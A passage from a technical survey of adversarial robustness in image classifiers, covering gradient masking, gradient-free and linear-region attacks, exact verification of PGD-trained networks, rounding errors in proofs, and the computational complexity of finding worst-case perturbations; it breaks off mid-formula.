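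Masking became a much larger problem when Tramèr and Boneh (2019) enlarged the threat set in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*. They trained an MNIST network on gradient attacks in three norms: ℓ∞, ℓ2 (Euclidean length) and ℓ1 (the sum of the changes to all pixels). The network learned to resist the ℓ∞ attacks but only appeared robust to the other two. Gradient-free attacks reduced its accuracy to 52%. All three kinds of perturbation were in the training threat set, so this result is a counterexample to the idea that training on strong gradient attacks prevents masking. Tramèr and Boneh suggest training on gradient-free attacks instead, although this takes more computation.

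*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) links this failure to thresholding filters in the first layer. Across its MNIST networks, these filters correlated strongly with weakness to decision-based ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. A training method that produced fewer of them also produced a network more resistant to those attacks.

In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) found that Mądry's network is highly vulnerable to ℓ2 perturbations and to ℓ0 perturbations, which change a few pixels by any amount. They judged it not much better as a defence than rounding each pixel to black or white. Their attacks fall outside the ℓ∞ threat set used in training, which lets each pixel change by at most 0.3. An ℓ2 perturbation of length 2 can turn four black pixels white. The vulnerability therefore does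 not show that PGD training failed against attacks inside the threat set.

PGD can badly overestimate a network's robustness to perturbations the network was not trained on. Mądry and colleagues used PGD to test such a network against ℓ2 perturbations and reported good accuracy even at length 4.5. When Andriushchenko and colleagues repeated the test on the same kind of network at length 2.5, accuracy was 36.0% under PGD with 100 restarts and 2.4% under one run of Square Attack.

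### Searching the linear regions of a ReLU network

*A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* (Croce and Hein, 2018) describes another attack that does not climb the loss surface. The attack uses the network's weights, so beating PGD is less surprising for it than for Square Attack. It falls outside the universality claim but still bears on whether PGD measures robustness correctly.

The attack relies on the fact that a ReLU network is piecewise linear. As long as every ReLU stays on or stays off, the outputs are an exact linear function $Vz+a$ of the input $z$. The inputs that share one on-off pattern form a region with flat sides. Inside one region, the smallest perturbation $\delta$ that changes the answer from class $c$ to class $l$ is the solution of

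$$\min_{\delta}\lVert\delta\rVert_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad (V_l-V_c)(x+\delta)+a_l-a_c\ge 0$$

with $x+\delta$ confined to the region and to valid pixel values. This is a convex problem, so a solver can find its true minimum, with no risk of stopping at a merely local one.

Solving the problem in every region would give the exact worst case, but the number of regions grows exponentially with the network's depth, so the attack samples regions instead. It keeps the closest adversarial example found so far, picks random points near it, and solves the problem in the regions that contain those points.

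On two small, ordinarily trained MNIST networks, an exact solver confirmed that the attack had found the smallest possible perturbation for all 50 test images. The perturbations from Carlini and Wagner's gradient attack were longer than the minimum by an average of 3% on one network and 7% on the other, and by about 45% in the worst cases. On larger adversarially trained networks, neither attack always found the smaller perturbation. For one MNIST network, Carlini and Wagner's perturbations were 7% longer on average, but on at least one image theirs was less than half as long as the other attack's.

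*Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (Croce, Rauber and Hein, 2019) extended the attack to networks with more than 2.8 million units. The table gives the accuracy of three MNIST networks on 500 test images against ℓ2 perturbations of length 2.

| Training | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 10,000 starts | Carlini and Wagner | Linear regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
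| Ordinary | 10.6% | 2.8% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| PGD, ℓ2 length 2 | 69.8% | 67.2% | 70.6% | 68.0% |
| PGD, ℓ∞ ε = 0.3 | 81.2% | 53.6% | 64.4% | 3.2% |

The ℓ∞-trained network from the MNIST contest is hardly more robust to ℓ2 attacks than the ordinary network. Even with ten thousand restarts, PGD overestimated the ℓ∞-trained network's accuracy under these attacks by at least 50 points. This large error appears only where the training and test norms differ. On the network trained on ℓ2 perturbations of the same length, PGD did slightly better than the linear-region attack.

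CIFAR-10 shows no comparable gap, even when the attack uses a different norm from training. On 100 images, the linear-region attack and PGD with 1,000 restarts stayed within three points of each other on Mądry's ℓ∞-trained network at all five ℓ2 perturbation sizes. This fits the pixel-threshold explanation, since thresholds suit MNIST's nearly black-and-white pixels much better than those of colour photographs. However, all these experiments measured perturbations in ℓ2, so they do not test whether PGD misses adversarial examples in the ℓ∞ ball.

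### Query limits in high dimension

When a gradient-free attack fails to improve on PGD, the result is only as informative as the search was thorough, and searching gets harder as the number of pixels grows. SPSA illustrates the cost. If $J$ is nearly linear and its gradient has length $\lVert g\rVert$, a single estimate of one pixel's entry is off by about $\lVert g\rVert$, and averaging $n$ estimates reduces the error to $\lVert g\rVert/\sqrt{n}$. A typical entry among $d$ pixel values has size $\lVert g\rVert/\sqrt{d}$. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore

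$$\sqrt{n/d}$$

Averaging 8,192 gradient estimates for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 1.6, and the result has the right sign for about 95% of typical pixel values. For a 224 × 224 colour image from ImageNet, which has 150,528 values, the ratio is 0.23 and the sign is right about 59% of the time. Matching the CIFAR-10 precision would take about 800,000 queries per step, whereas PGD gets the exact gradient from one forward and one backward pass.

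Random search also finds fewer errors than gradient attacks do. Square Attack caused 79% as many new errors as the best gradient attack on Mądry's CIFAR-10 network, and 46% as many on the PGD-trained ImageNet network that Croce and Hein tested. An attack that misses at least a fifth of the known mistakes gives little assurance about images that have withstood every gradient attack, because any mistakes remaining there are probably harder to find.

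Agreement between gradient-based and gradient-free attacks is still useful evidence against widespread masking. When a defence hid many easily reachable mistakes, as PixelDefend and clean logit pairing did, gradient-free attacks found them within ordinary budgets. They found no comparable set of hidden mistakes in PGD-trained CIFAR-10 networks. But a CIFAR-10 ball has $2^{3072}$ corners, or about $10^{925}$, and SPSA, Square Attack and PGD could all miss adversarial examples confined to a tiny part of the ball.

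## Exact verification of small PGD-trained networks

When every attack on an image fails, either the network is robust on that image or the attacks missed an adversarial example. A complete verifier can determine which is true, so running one to completion on every test image gives the exact number of vulnerable images that PGD missed. Complete verifiers finish only on small networks, mostly ones trained on MNIST. On these networks, PGD has overestimated robust accuracy by amounts ranging from less than one percentage point to more than ten.

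### Turning a network into constraints

The verifier has to determine whether the threat set contains an input for which some wrong class has a higher logit than the correct one. Most of the constraints in this problem are linear, because an ℓ∞ ball limits each pixel to a range and each layer computes weighted sums. The exception is the ReLU, $y=\max(z,0)$, where $z$ is the unit's input and $y$ its output. It has two linear pieces, and the verifier has to cover both.

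A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver treats each ReLU as a choice between two cases:

$$(z\le 0 \text{ and } y=0)\quad\text{or}\quad(z\ge 0\text{ and }y=z)$$

An SMT solver searches for a choice of cases, active or inactive for each ReLU, that satisfies all the constraints together. Any solution is an adversarial example, and if no choice works, the image is robust. Reluplex, an SMT solver from 2017, extends the simplex method for linear programs and splits a ReLU into its two cases only when it has to.

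A mixed-integer program expresses the same choice with a variable $a$ that must be 0 or 1. If the unit's input always lies between $l$ and $u$, with $l$ negative and $u$ positive, the constraints that Tjeng and colleagues use are

$$y\le z-l(1-a),\qquad y\ge z,\qquad y\le ua,\qquad y\ge 0$$

For a ReLU with input between −1 and 1, they become

$$y\le z+1-a,\qquad y\ge z,\qquad y\le a,\qquad y\ge 0$$

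If $a=0$, the last two constraints force $y=0$, and the second constraint then requires $z\le 0$. If $a=1$, the first two force $y=z$, and the fourth requires $z\ge 0$. The constraints therefore allow exactly the points on the ReLU's graph.

If $a$ could take any value between 0 and 1, the first and third constraints would only imply $y\le(z+1)/2$. The allowed points would then fill a triangle. This triangle includes the point $z=0$, $y=0.5$, even though the ReLU outputs 0 when $z=0$. Incomplete verifiers commonly use this triangle as a relaxation. A complete verifier also starts from it, but then sets $a$ to 0 and to 1 for one unit after another and solves a linear program for each case.

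In an invented example with a single ReLU, $y=\max(0,z)$, the correct class beats the wrong one by a margin of $0.6+0.7z-y$, and the attacker may choose any $z$ between −1 and 1. The solver checks the ReLU's two states separately, using a binary variable $a$. When the ReLU is active ($a=1$), $y=z$ and the margin is $0.6-0.3z$, which is never less than 0.3, so there is no adversarial example with $z$ between 0 and 1. When it is inactive ($a=0$), $y=0$ and the margin is $0.6+0.7z$, which falls to −0.1 at $z=-1$, and the solver returns that point as an adversarial example. PGD started at $z=0.5$ would move to $z=1$ and stop there, where the margin is still 0.3.

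Each unstable ReLU, one that is on for some allowed perturbations and off for others, can double the number of cases. The general problem is NP-complete, and the known methods take exponential time in the worst case. A stable ReLU needs no $a$, because $y$ is always 0 or always equal to $z$, so good bounds on each unit's input greatly reduce the computation. Tjeng and colleagues compute quick bounds first and solve a linear program for a tighter one only where the quick bound doesn't show that a unit is stable. When they computed bounds over all valid images instead of just the threat set, the average time per image on one network rose from 3.5 to 58 seconds.

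Exact verification often takes far less search than the worst case. In a PGD-trained network with 400 ReLUs, an average of 55 were unstable at ε = 0.1, which allows up to $2^{55}$ on-off patterns, or about $10^{16}$. The solver's case-by-case search needed an average of 87 linear programs per image, and more than half of the images needed none.

### The smallest successful perturbation

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, measured how close a gradient attack comes to the smallest perturbation that works. They used an MNIST network with 24 units in each layer and fewer than 100 hidden units altogether, and a PGD-trained version of it. For 10 test images, they took each of the nine wrong classes as a target, which gave 90 pairs per network. They handled each pair as follows:

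1. Run Carlini and Wagner's gradient attack to find a first adversarial example. Its distance from the image is an upper limit on the minimum.
2. Use Reluplex to check whether the target class can be reached within a smaller distance. If so, lower the upper limit, and if not, raise the lower one.
3. Repeat until the two limits are within 0.001 of each other.

The table gives the average ℓ∞ distances for the pairs on which Reluplex finished. The last column is the average of the reductions for individual pairs.

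| Network and pairs | Gradient attack | True minimum | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 38 solved pairs | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| PGD-trained, 81 solved pairs | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, 35 pairs solved on both | 0.042 | 0.039 | 12.3% |
| PGD-trained, the same 35 pairs | 0.180 | 0.165 | 11.2% |

On the 35 pairs solved for both networks, PGD training raised the average minimum distance to an adversarial example 4.2-fold. Because these are true minima, the increase holds against every possible attack on these images within the ℓ∞ norm, and masking alone cannot explain it. In 7 of the 35 pairs, however, the nearest adversarial example was closer after PGD training, by an average of 12.8%.

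Some of the gradient attack's errors were much larger than the average. In many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's result, and these errors tended to occur together. For a digit 9 on the PGD-trained network, the true minima for different targets were between 21% and 47% smaller. In the worst cases, gradient descent had started by moving away from the nearest adversarial example. It found that example when the search started a small step closer to it, but random steps helped little. This suggests that random restarts would not have fixed these errors.

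Carlini and colleagues read their results as support for the universality claim. There is a good argument for this, since no attack can beat the true minimum. If one gradient attack already comes within about 12% of it on average, other first-order attacks can do little better. The attack also came about equally close to the minimum on both networks, so PGD training had not made the remaining adversarial examples harder for it to find.

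But they measured Carlini and Wagner's attack, which directly minimises distance, whereas the universality claim is about PGD. A small error in distance can also make an attack fail completely at a fixed radius. If the nearest adversarial example is at distance 0.193 and the nearest one the attack finds is at 0.211, the image passes a test at ε = 0.2 despite being vulnerable.

The timeouts make the 4.2-fold figure less representative. Reluplex finished on only 38 of the 90 pairs for the ordinary network, and these had unusually close adversarial examples. The gradient attack's average distance was 0.042 for those pairs and 0.063 for all 90. If the best distances found for all 90 pairs replace the proven minima, the average rises about 3.3-fold, from 0.061 for the ordinary network to 0.203 for the PGD-trained one. Neither average is a proven minimum, so the true ratio could be higher or lower.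 With only ten images and a small network, these results are better evidence that PGD training can produce real robustness than of how much it produces elsewhere.

For the ℓ1 norm, Carlini and colleagues had to encode the absolute change to each pixel as $|x|=\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)-x$, which adds one ReLU for each of the 784 pixels. Reluplex then finished on 64 pairs for the PGD-trained network and only 6 for the ordinary one. On those 64, the true minimum distortions were on average 6.3% smaller than those the attack found.

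### How many vulnerable images PGD misses

Tjeng and colleagues measured how often PGD fails to find adversarial examples that exist, using all 10,000 MNIST test images. One of their PGD-trained networks, with two hidden layers of 200 units, misclassified 4.02% of the unaltered images. PGD at ε = 0.1 raised the error to 9.03%, and exact verification showed that the true error at that radius was 9.74%.

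The network misclassified 4.02% of the test images without any attack. Another 5.72%, or 572 images, were classified correctly but had an adversarial example in the ball. PGD found one for 501 of these images and missed the other 71, about one in eight. Some images that withstood PGD were therefore still vulnerable to other attacks in the threat set, although PGD overestimated the network's accuracy under attack by less than a percentage point.

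The exact result also explains why earlier bounds on this network's error were so far apart. The best previous certificate had shown only that the error was at most 15.41%, which was 6.38 points above the error PGD found. Of that gap, 5.67 points came from the earlier verifier's loose bound and 0.71 from adversarial examples that PGD missed.

Tjeng and colleagues trained this network at ε = 0.15, with 200 PGD steps per image, so the test at ε = 0.1 covered a smaller ball than the training. The share of misses could differ at the full training radius.

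An exact solver could not settle every test image for a PGD-trained convolutional network with 4,804 ReLUs, even with 20 minutes per image. PGD raised the network's error from 0.96% to 4.10%, while the solver showed that the true error under attack was between 4.21% and 7.21%. PGD therefore missed between about 3% and 50% of the correctly classified images that were vulnerable. Another network with the same architecture, trained on a relaxation to make its robustness easier to prove, took about a fortieth of the time per image. It averaged 121 unstable ReLUs, compared with 546 in the PGD-trained network.

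The solver did resolve relaxation-trained networks at larger radii. The error rates in the table below include images that the network misclassified without an attack, but the last column excludes them.

| Training | ε | Error on unaltered images | Error under PGD | Exact error | Vulnerable images PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 12% |
| Relaxation | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
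| Relaxation | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| Relaxation | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| Relaxation | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

At ε = 0.4, PGD missed 976 of the 2,285 vulnerable images. The networks in the last four rows never trained on PGD's perturbations, so they cannot have learned to resist PGD specifically. Part of the gap may come from a weak version of the attack, because Lee and Chandrakasan's ordinary PGD came within 2.6 points of the exact figure on a small MNIST network that was also trained for provable robustness at ε = 0.4.

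In each of 11 combinations of network and radius, Tjeng and colleagues found adversarial examples that PGD had missed. They also found one for every image on which PGD had succeeded. One combination used a relaxation-trained CIFAR-10 network with more than 100,000 ReLUs. At ε = 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, its error under PGD was 76.52%, while its true adversarial error was at least 77.29%.

### Adversarial examples just inside the ball

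To see which images PGD misses, Tjeng and colleagues sorted the vulnerable images by distance to the nearest adversarial example and ran PGD once on each. PGD nearly always succeeded when that distance was small, but its success rate dropped sharply as the distance approached ε.

The likely reason is that fewer starting points lead to a mistake when the nearest adversarial example is just inside the edge of the ball, since the only mistakes may be in a small corner. When the nearest one is far inside the ball, much of the ball beyond it probably also contains mistakes, so many starting points lead to one.

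A simplified calculation shows how little room for error an attack has when the smallest perturbation that fools the network is close to ε. Suppose ε = 0.1, all 784 pixels of an MNIST image affect the loss equally and linearly, and the attack moves every pixel by the full 0.1 but moves some in the wrong direction. If the smallest perturbation that fools the network is 0.05, the attack can get 196 pixels wrong and still succeed. If it is 0.09, the attack can get 39 wrong, and if it is 0.099, only 3. PGD would get every pixel right if the loss were linear, but the signs of a real network's gradient vary across the ball, so a few wrong pixels are likely.

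The pattern also fits Carlini and colleagues' results. At ε = 0.1, an attack whose distances are about 12% too long will miss images whose true minimum distance is between about 0.088 and 0.1. These misses matter little for estimating roughly how large a perturbation a network withstands, because the attack would succeed on the same images in a slightly larger ball. They matter more for reporting accuracy at one fixed radius, which is how researchers usually compare defences.

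Tjeng and colleagues point out that a training method could exploit this weakness by moving as many adversarial examples as possible to just inside ε. The network would then look robust to PGD but still be vulnerable. PGD training might do some of this by accident, since it penalises only the adversarial examples that PGD finds. There is no direct evidence that it does, because all the networks in this experiment were relaxation-trained.

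### MNIST test image 1365

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, examined a case in which PGD missed an adversarial example. They trained a medium-sized convolutional network at ε = 0.1 by minimising an upper bound on the worst-case loss, then attacked it on MNIST test image 1365, a handwritten eight. PGD took 200 steps from each of 10 random starts, and the network still classified the worst image PGD found as an eight. A mixed-integer solver then found a perturbation of the same maximum size that made the network classify the image as a two.

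To see why PGD failed, they plotted the loss on a two-dimensional slice through the ball. One axis ran from the original image towards PGD's best perturbation, and the other towards the solver's. They identified two causes:

- **A small target.** The mistakes occupied only a corner of the slice. Unless PGD's step size shrinks enough, its steps and the projection that follows each one can make the search bounce between the edges of the ball without reaching the corner.
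- **A misleading gradient.** Over a large part of the slice, the gradient pointed towards PGD's inferior maximum rather than the solver's adversarial example.

The second cause seems more basic, because even a perfectly chosen step size would not correct a gradient that points to the wrong maximum. Bouncing also requires the gradient's signs to change from step to step. As long as each pixel's gradient keeps the same sign, clipping helps PGD reach a corner of the ℓ∞ ball. However, the plot shows only a two-dimensional slice of the 784-dimensional ball, so it may leave out routes to the mistake.

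Such images are rare at this radius. For the best network that Gowal and colleagues trained with these bounds, the error at ε = 0.1 was 2.11% under PGD and the true error was at most 2.23%, so at most 12 images in 10,000 could be like image 1365. At ε = 0.4, the figures were 10.34% and at most 14.88%. The PGD-trained networks in the same comparison had lower error under PGD on MNIST, but the solver could not prove anything useful about them within ten minutes per image. Exact results therefore come disproportionately from networks trained to be easy to verify, and branch-and-bound methods for larger networks usually leave some images undecided.

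### Binarised networks

Exact verification is much faster if the network does little arithmetic. In a binarised network, every hidden unit outputs 0 or 1 and every weight is −1 or 1, or 0 where training has removed a connection. Each hidden unit then only counts how many conditions on its inputs hold, and turns on if there are enough. For example, a unit with the rule $p+q-r\ge 1$ turns on exactly when at least two of three conditions hold: $p$ is on, $q$ is on, and $r$ is off. A Boolean satisfiability (SAT) solver can work with such conditions without real-number arithmetic.

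Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, adapted a SAT solver to handle these counting rules directly. They also trained the networks to have few connections and low thresholds. On a sample of 40 MNIST images at ε = 0.3, the penalty that keeps thresholds low cut the average solving time for their larger network from about 40 minutes to 5 milliseconds. They verified every test image without a timeout. The table gives the share of test images classified correctly, with ε on the 0-to-1 scale for MNIST and the 0-to-255 scale for CIFAR-10.

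| Network | ε | Unaltered images | Under PGD | Exact | Vulnerable images PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small | 0.1 | 97.44% | 93.47% | 89.29% | 51% |
| MNIST, large | 0.1 | 97.46% | 95.47% | 91.68% | 66% |
| MNIST, small | 0.3 | 94.31% | 80.70% | 66.42% | 51% |
| MNIST, large | 0.3 | 96.36% | 87.90% | 77.59% | 55% |
| CIFAR-10, small | 2 | 46.58% | 33.70% | 26.13% | 37% |
| CIFAR-10, large | 2 | 47.35% | 38.22% | 30.49% | 46% |
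| CIFAR-10, small | 8 | 37.75% | 24.60% | 18.93% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10, large | 8 | 35.00% | 26.41% | 22.55% | 31% |

PGD overestimated the networks' accuracy by 3.8 to 14.3 points, although they had trained on PGD perturbations. The main reason is that their units jump from 0 to 1, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Researchers train and attack such networks by replacing the jump with a smooth function when they compute gradients, so PGD follows the gradient of a different function from the one it is attacking.

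Jia and Rinard tested how the choice of substitute affects robustness, using the larger CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8. With the usual substitute, PGD training produced a network with 22.79% accuracy under PGD but only 11.13% under exact verification. A smoother substitute gave 24.98% and 14.70%. They then adjusted the substitute before each epoch to make PGD as successful as possible, which gave 24.69% and 20.08%. This adjustment raised exact robust accuracy by more than five points but slightly lowered accuracy under PGD, so anyone comparing the last two networks by PGD accuracy would have chosen the less robust one. Adding the solver's adversarial examples to the last ten epochs of training raised exact robust accuracy to 22.55%.

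The gaps found in binarised networks also appear in ordinary ReLU networks, in results from Xiao, Tjeng and others that Jia and Rinard list. Those networks were trained on PGD perturbations, with a penalty on unstable ReLUs so that a solver could verify them. The small MNIST network at ε = 0.3 classified 97.33% of unaltered images correctly and 92.05% under PGD. The solver proved 80.68% robust and timed out on 1.02%, so the true robust accuracy was at most 81.70%. PGD therefore overestimated robust accuracy by at least 10 points and found only about a third of the correctly classified images that were vulnerable. For the small CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8, the overestimate was at least 4 points.

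Among the ordinary networks here that were trained with PGD at the test radius and that solvers have nearly resolved, this is the largest known error for PGD. The penalty could have contributed by changing the loss surface, and a stronger attack might have found many of the missed examples. On Mądry's own MNIST network, trained without the penalty, the best attacks have lowered accuracy by less than two points from the 50-restart PGD figure. These studies include no comparable exact figure from a solver for that network, so how much those attacks still miss is unknown.

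### Rounding errors and "exact" proofs

Most exact verifiers prove statements about a network that computes with real numbers. A computer stores numbers with limited precision and rounds after each operation, so the network that runs is slightly different. Rounding also makes the result depend on the order of operations. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 1 − 1,000 gives 0, because 1,001 rounds to 1,000, while 1,000 − 1,000 + 1 gives 1.

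Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that this difference can invalidate a proof. They efficiently found inputs that contradicted a complete verifier's robustness claims about a network someone else had trained.

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, found similar failures on unmodified networks. They looked for adversarial examples within the Euclidean distance that a verifier had certified as safe. On one MNIST network, they succeeded up to 15% of the time when they measured the perturbation's length with ordinary computer arithmetic, which also rounds. They still succeeded sometimes, but less often, when they used a guaranteed upper limit on the length. Many of these perturbations were only slightly shorter than the certified distance, and ordinary PGD steps are too coarse to exploit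 such a small gap. Subtracting a small safety margin from the certified distance does not solve the problem in general, because the rounding error depends on the model and the data.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, strengthened the objection. A verifier can handle its own rounding perfectly and still prove something only about the network as computed with exact real numbers. They built networks whose behaviour depended on the precision or order of the arithmetic. One classified 98.11% of test images correctly at one precision and 0.11% at another. They tested eight verifiers, including the one by Tjeng and colleagues, and none reliably detected the hidden behaviour that depended on precision.

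Someone has to plant that behaviour deliberately, so these networks do not show that rounding distorts the results for ordinary PGD-trained networks. In ordinary networks, rounding should matter only when the correct class leads by an extremely small amount at some point in the ball. The objection also applies only to proofs of robustness, because when a solver returns an adversarial example, anyone can check it by running the network. The evidence that PGD misses adversarial examples is therefore less vulnerable to rounding errors than the evidence that PGD training pushed them 4.2 times further away.

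Jia and Rinard argue that binarised networks avoid the problem because their verification needs no floating-point arithmetic. Jin and colleagues propose computing certificates with intervals rounded outwards, so that each interval is sure to contain the true value. Szász and colleagues proved that interval methods may still fail to cover a deployed network's outputs if the order of its additions is unknown or varies between runs, as it often does on parallel hardware. If the order is fixed, intervals that follow the same order, precision and rounding rules give a valid proof for the deployed network. Szász and colleagues also mention fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding error has a known limit, as another remedy.

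## Computational complexity of finding the worst perturbation

Complete verifiers handle only small networks, partly because the problem they solve is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can find the worst perturbation in polynomial time for every ReLU network. PGD with a practical number of steps and restarts runs in polynomial time from random starting points. If randomness does not make NP-hard problems easy, PGD must therefore fail on some networks, though not necessarily on the ones people train.

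### From a logic puzzle to a network

Given a ReLU network, an input $x$ and a radius $\varepsilon$, the decision problem is whether the network classifies any point within $\varepsilon$ of $x$ differently from $x$. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Here the proof is an adversarial example, which anyone can check by running the network. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every other problem in NP can be quickly translated into it, so a fast algorithm for it would solve them all quickly.

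Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved NP-completeness for a slightly more general problem, with linear conditions on the network's inputs and outputs. They translated 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$", and the question is whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. Write 1 for true and 0 for false, and let $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$ be the values of a clause's three terms. A single ReLU then computes the clause:

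$$y=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-q_1-q_2-q_3)$$

If all three terms are 0, the ReLU outputs 1 and $y=0$. If at least one term is 1, the ReLU outputs 0 and $y=1$. A negated variable enters as $1-x$, so the clause above becomes $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1-x_3)$, which is 0 only when $x_1=0$, $x_2=1$ and $x_3=0$. The clause outputs sum to the number of clauses exactly when the formula is true.

But the inputs are real numbers, so an attacker could set a variable to 0.5. Katz and colleagues added ReLUs that were supposed to force each input close to 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, pointed out that these ReLUs also allow 0.5. They also found a gap in the argument that the problem is in NP, since a real-valued adversarial example might need too many digits to write down. They repaired both gaps, so the theorem still holds.

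Their repair of the first gap uses the expression $\mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac12-x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac12)$, which equals $|x-\tfrac12|$. Between 0 and 1, it reaches its maximum of one half only at the two ends. For a formula with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses, they build a network with one hidden layer and one output:

$$F(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|x_i-\tfrac12\right|-\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathrm{ReLU}(1-q_{j1}-q_{j2}-q_{j3})$$

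If every pixel of the original image is 0.5 and $\varepsilon=0.5$, the threat set contains every possible image. The first sum reaches $n/2$ only when every pixel is black or white, and the second is a penalty that is zero only when every clause is true. $F$ therefore reaches $n/2$ exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula.

If no assignment satisfies the formula, and each clause has three different variables, then $F$ never exceeds $n/2-1$. The attacker can shrink a penalty by making pixels greyer, but this lowers the first sum by at least as much. So a classifier that changes its answer when $F$ passes $n/2-\tfrac12$ has an adversarial example in the ball exactly when the formula has a solution.

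PGD can get stuck on this network. With only the clause above, the network changes its answer when $F$ passes 1. At the image (0, 1, 0), which violates the clause, $F$ is 0.5. Raising $x_1$ to 0.1 lowers both the first sum and the penalty by 0.1, so $F$ does not change. The same happens with the other two pixels, so the gradient is zero and PGD stops, although setting $x_1$ to 1 would raise $F$ to 1.5. One restart would probably fix this. But in a formula with hundreds of clauses, images that violate a single clause can far outnumber those that violate none, and each of them is a local maximum.

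In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) proved that deciding whether an adversarial example exists is NP-complete for inputs of fixed precision, such as image files. Their result covers ℓ∞ and the other ℓp norms, and both targeted and untargeted attacks. Proving that an image has no adversarial example is coNP-complete, so short proofs of robustness probably do not exist for every network.

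### Simple networks and approximate answers

Sälzer and Lange showed that their more general version of the problem stays NP-hard even when every weight and bias is zero, a fixed positive number or a fixed negative number, or when each unit has at most two inputs. *Reluplex* and its successors face a related difficulty with other basic properties of networks, such as whether a network can produce every possible output, which *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) connects to verification.

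Finding the worst perturbation is tractable when the number of ReLUs is limited, because an algorithm can try every on-off pattern and solve the linear program for each one in polynomial time.

An approximate answer can be just as hard to guarantee. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always estimate to within a factor of $(1-o(1))\ln n$ the smallest ℓ1 distortion that changes a network's answer. Here $n$ is the number of neurons, and $o(1)$ shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. For 10,000 neurons, $\ln n$ is about 9.

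Their proof starts from set cover, the problem of choosing as few sets as possible from a collection so that together they contain every element. The network has one input for each set and one hidden unit for each element:

1. All the inputs start at 0. Raising one to 1 chooses that set and adds 1 to the ℓ1 distortion.
2. An element's unit turns on when a chosen set contains that element.
3. The network changes its answer when all the elements' units are on.

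The smallest successful distortion therefore matches the smallest number of sets needed to cover all the elements, and set cover is hard to approximate within this logarithmic factor. The proof's $n$ counts the elements but not the additional units for the sets, so the constant in front of the logarithm could be smaller when measured against the size of the whole network, but the growth is still logarithmic. The theorem concerns ℓ1 distortion and does not automatically apply to the ℓ∞ balls that most PGD training uses.

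### Training against a perfect attack

Training could be hard even if a defender could instantly find the worst perturbation for any network. Marro and Lombardi proved that it is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete to decide whether any permitted choice of weights makes a given ReLU network robust on even one input. $\Sigma_2^P$ is the class of problems that belong to NP if one can call on an instant solver for NP problems. Most complexity theorists believe that it is strictly larger than NP.

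The defender's problem is harder because it contains the attacker's. To determine whether any weights make every perturbation harmless, the defender has to check, for each candidate set of weights, whether a harmful perturbation exists, which is all the attacker has to do for one set. The theorem needs a restriction on the permitted weights because the defender could otherwise set the whole last layer to zero, and the resulting constant classifier would be perfectly robust but useless.

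PGD training approximates both the search for the worst perturbation and the search for robust weights. Even if PGD always finds the worst perturbation, gradient descent on the weights might never reach a robust network. Marro and Lombardi suggest that the asymmetry between attacking and defending helps explain why attackers keep breaking published defences. That may be part of the explanation, but many of those defences failed because of gradient masking.

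Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan (2019), in *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization*, give a clearer example of how requiring robustness can make learning computationally harder. They study classifiers that take the sign of a quadratic polynomial in the inputs. If some such classifier fits the data perfectly, a polynomial-time algorithm can learn an accurate one. But even if one of them is also perfectly robust at radius $\delta$, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find one whose error under attack at that radius is below a quarter, assuming, as above, that NP ≠ RP.

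### An attack from semidefinite programming

Awasthi and colleagues' positive results come from treating the attack as polynomial optimisation. If a classifier's answer is the sign of $g(x)$, and the answer at $x$ is negative, the attacker wants

$$\max_{\lVert z\rVert_\infty\le\delta} g(x+z)$$

If $g$ is linear, a single FGSM step finds the worst perturbation exactly. If $g$ is quadratic, with products such as $z_iz_j$, the problem is NP-hard.

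Their method replaces each number $z_i$ with a vector $u_i$ of length at most $\delta$, and each product $z_iz_j$ with the inner product $\langle u_i,u_j\rangle$. In the linear terms, $\langle u_i,u_0\rangle$ replaces $z_i$, where $u_0$ is a fixed unit vector. The result is a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem, so a solver can find its maximum in polynomial time without getting stuck at a lower local maximum. Every ordinary perturbation corresponds to vectors that all lie along $u_0$, so the program's maximum is at least as high as the true one. If the program's maximum is negative, the input is robust.

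To turn the vectors back into a perturbation, the algorithm takes the part of each $u_i$ along $u_0$ and adds a random multiple based on the rest:

$$\hat z_i=a_i+r_i\cdot\zeta$$

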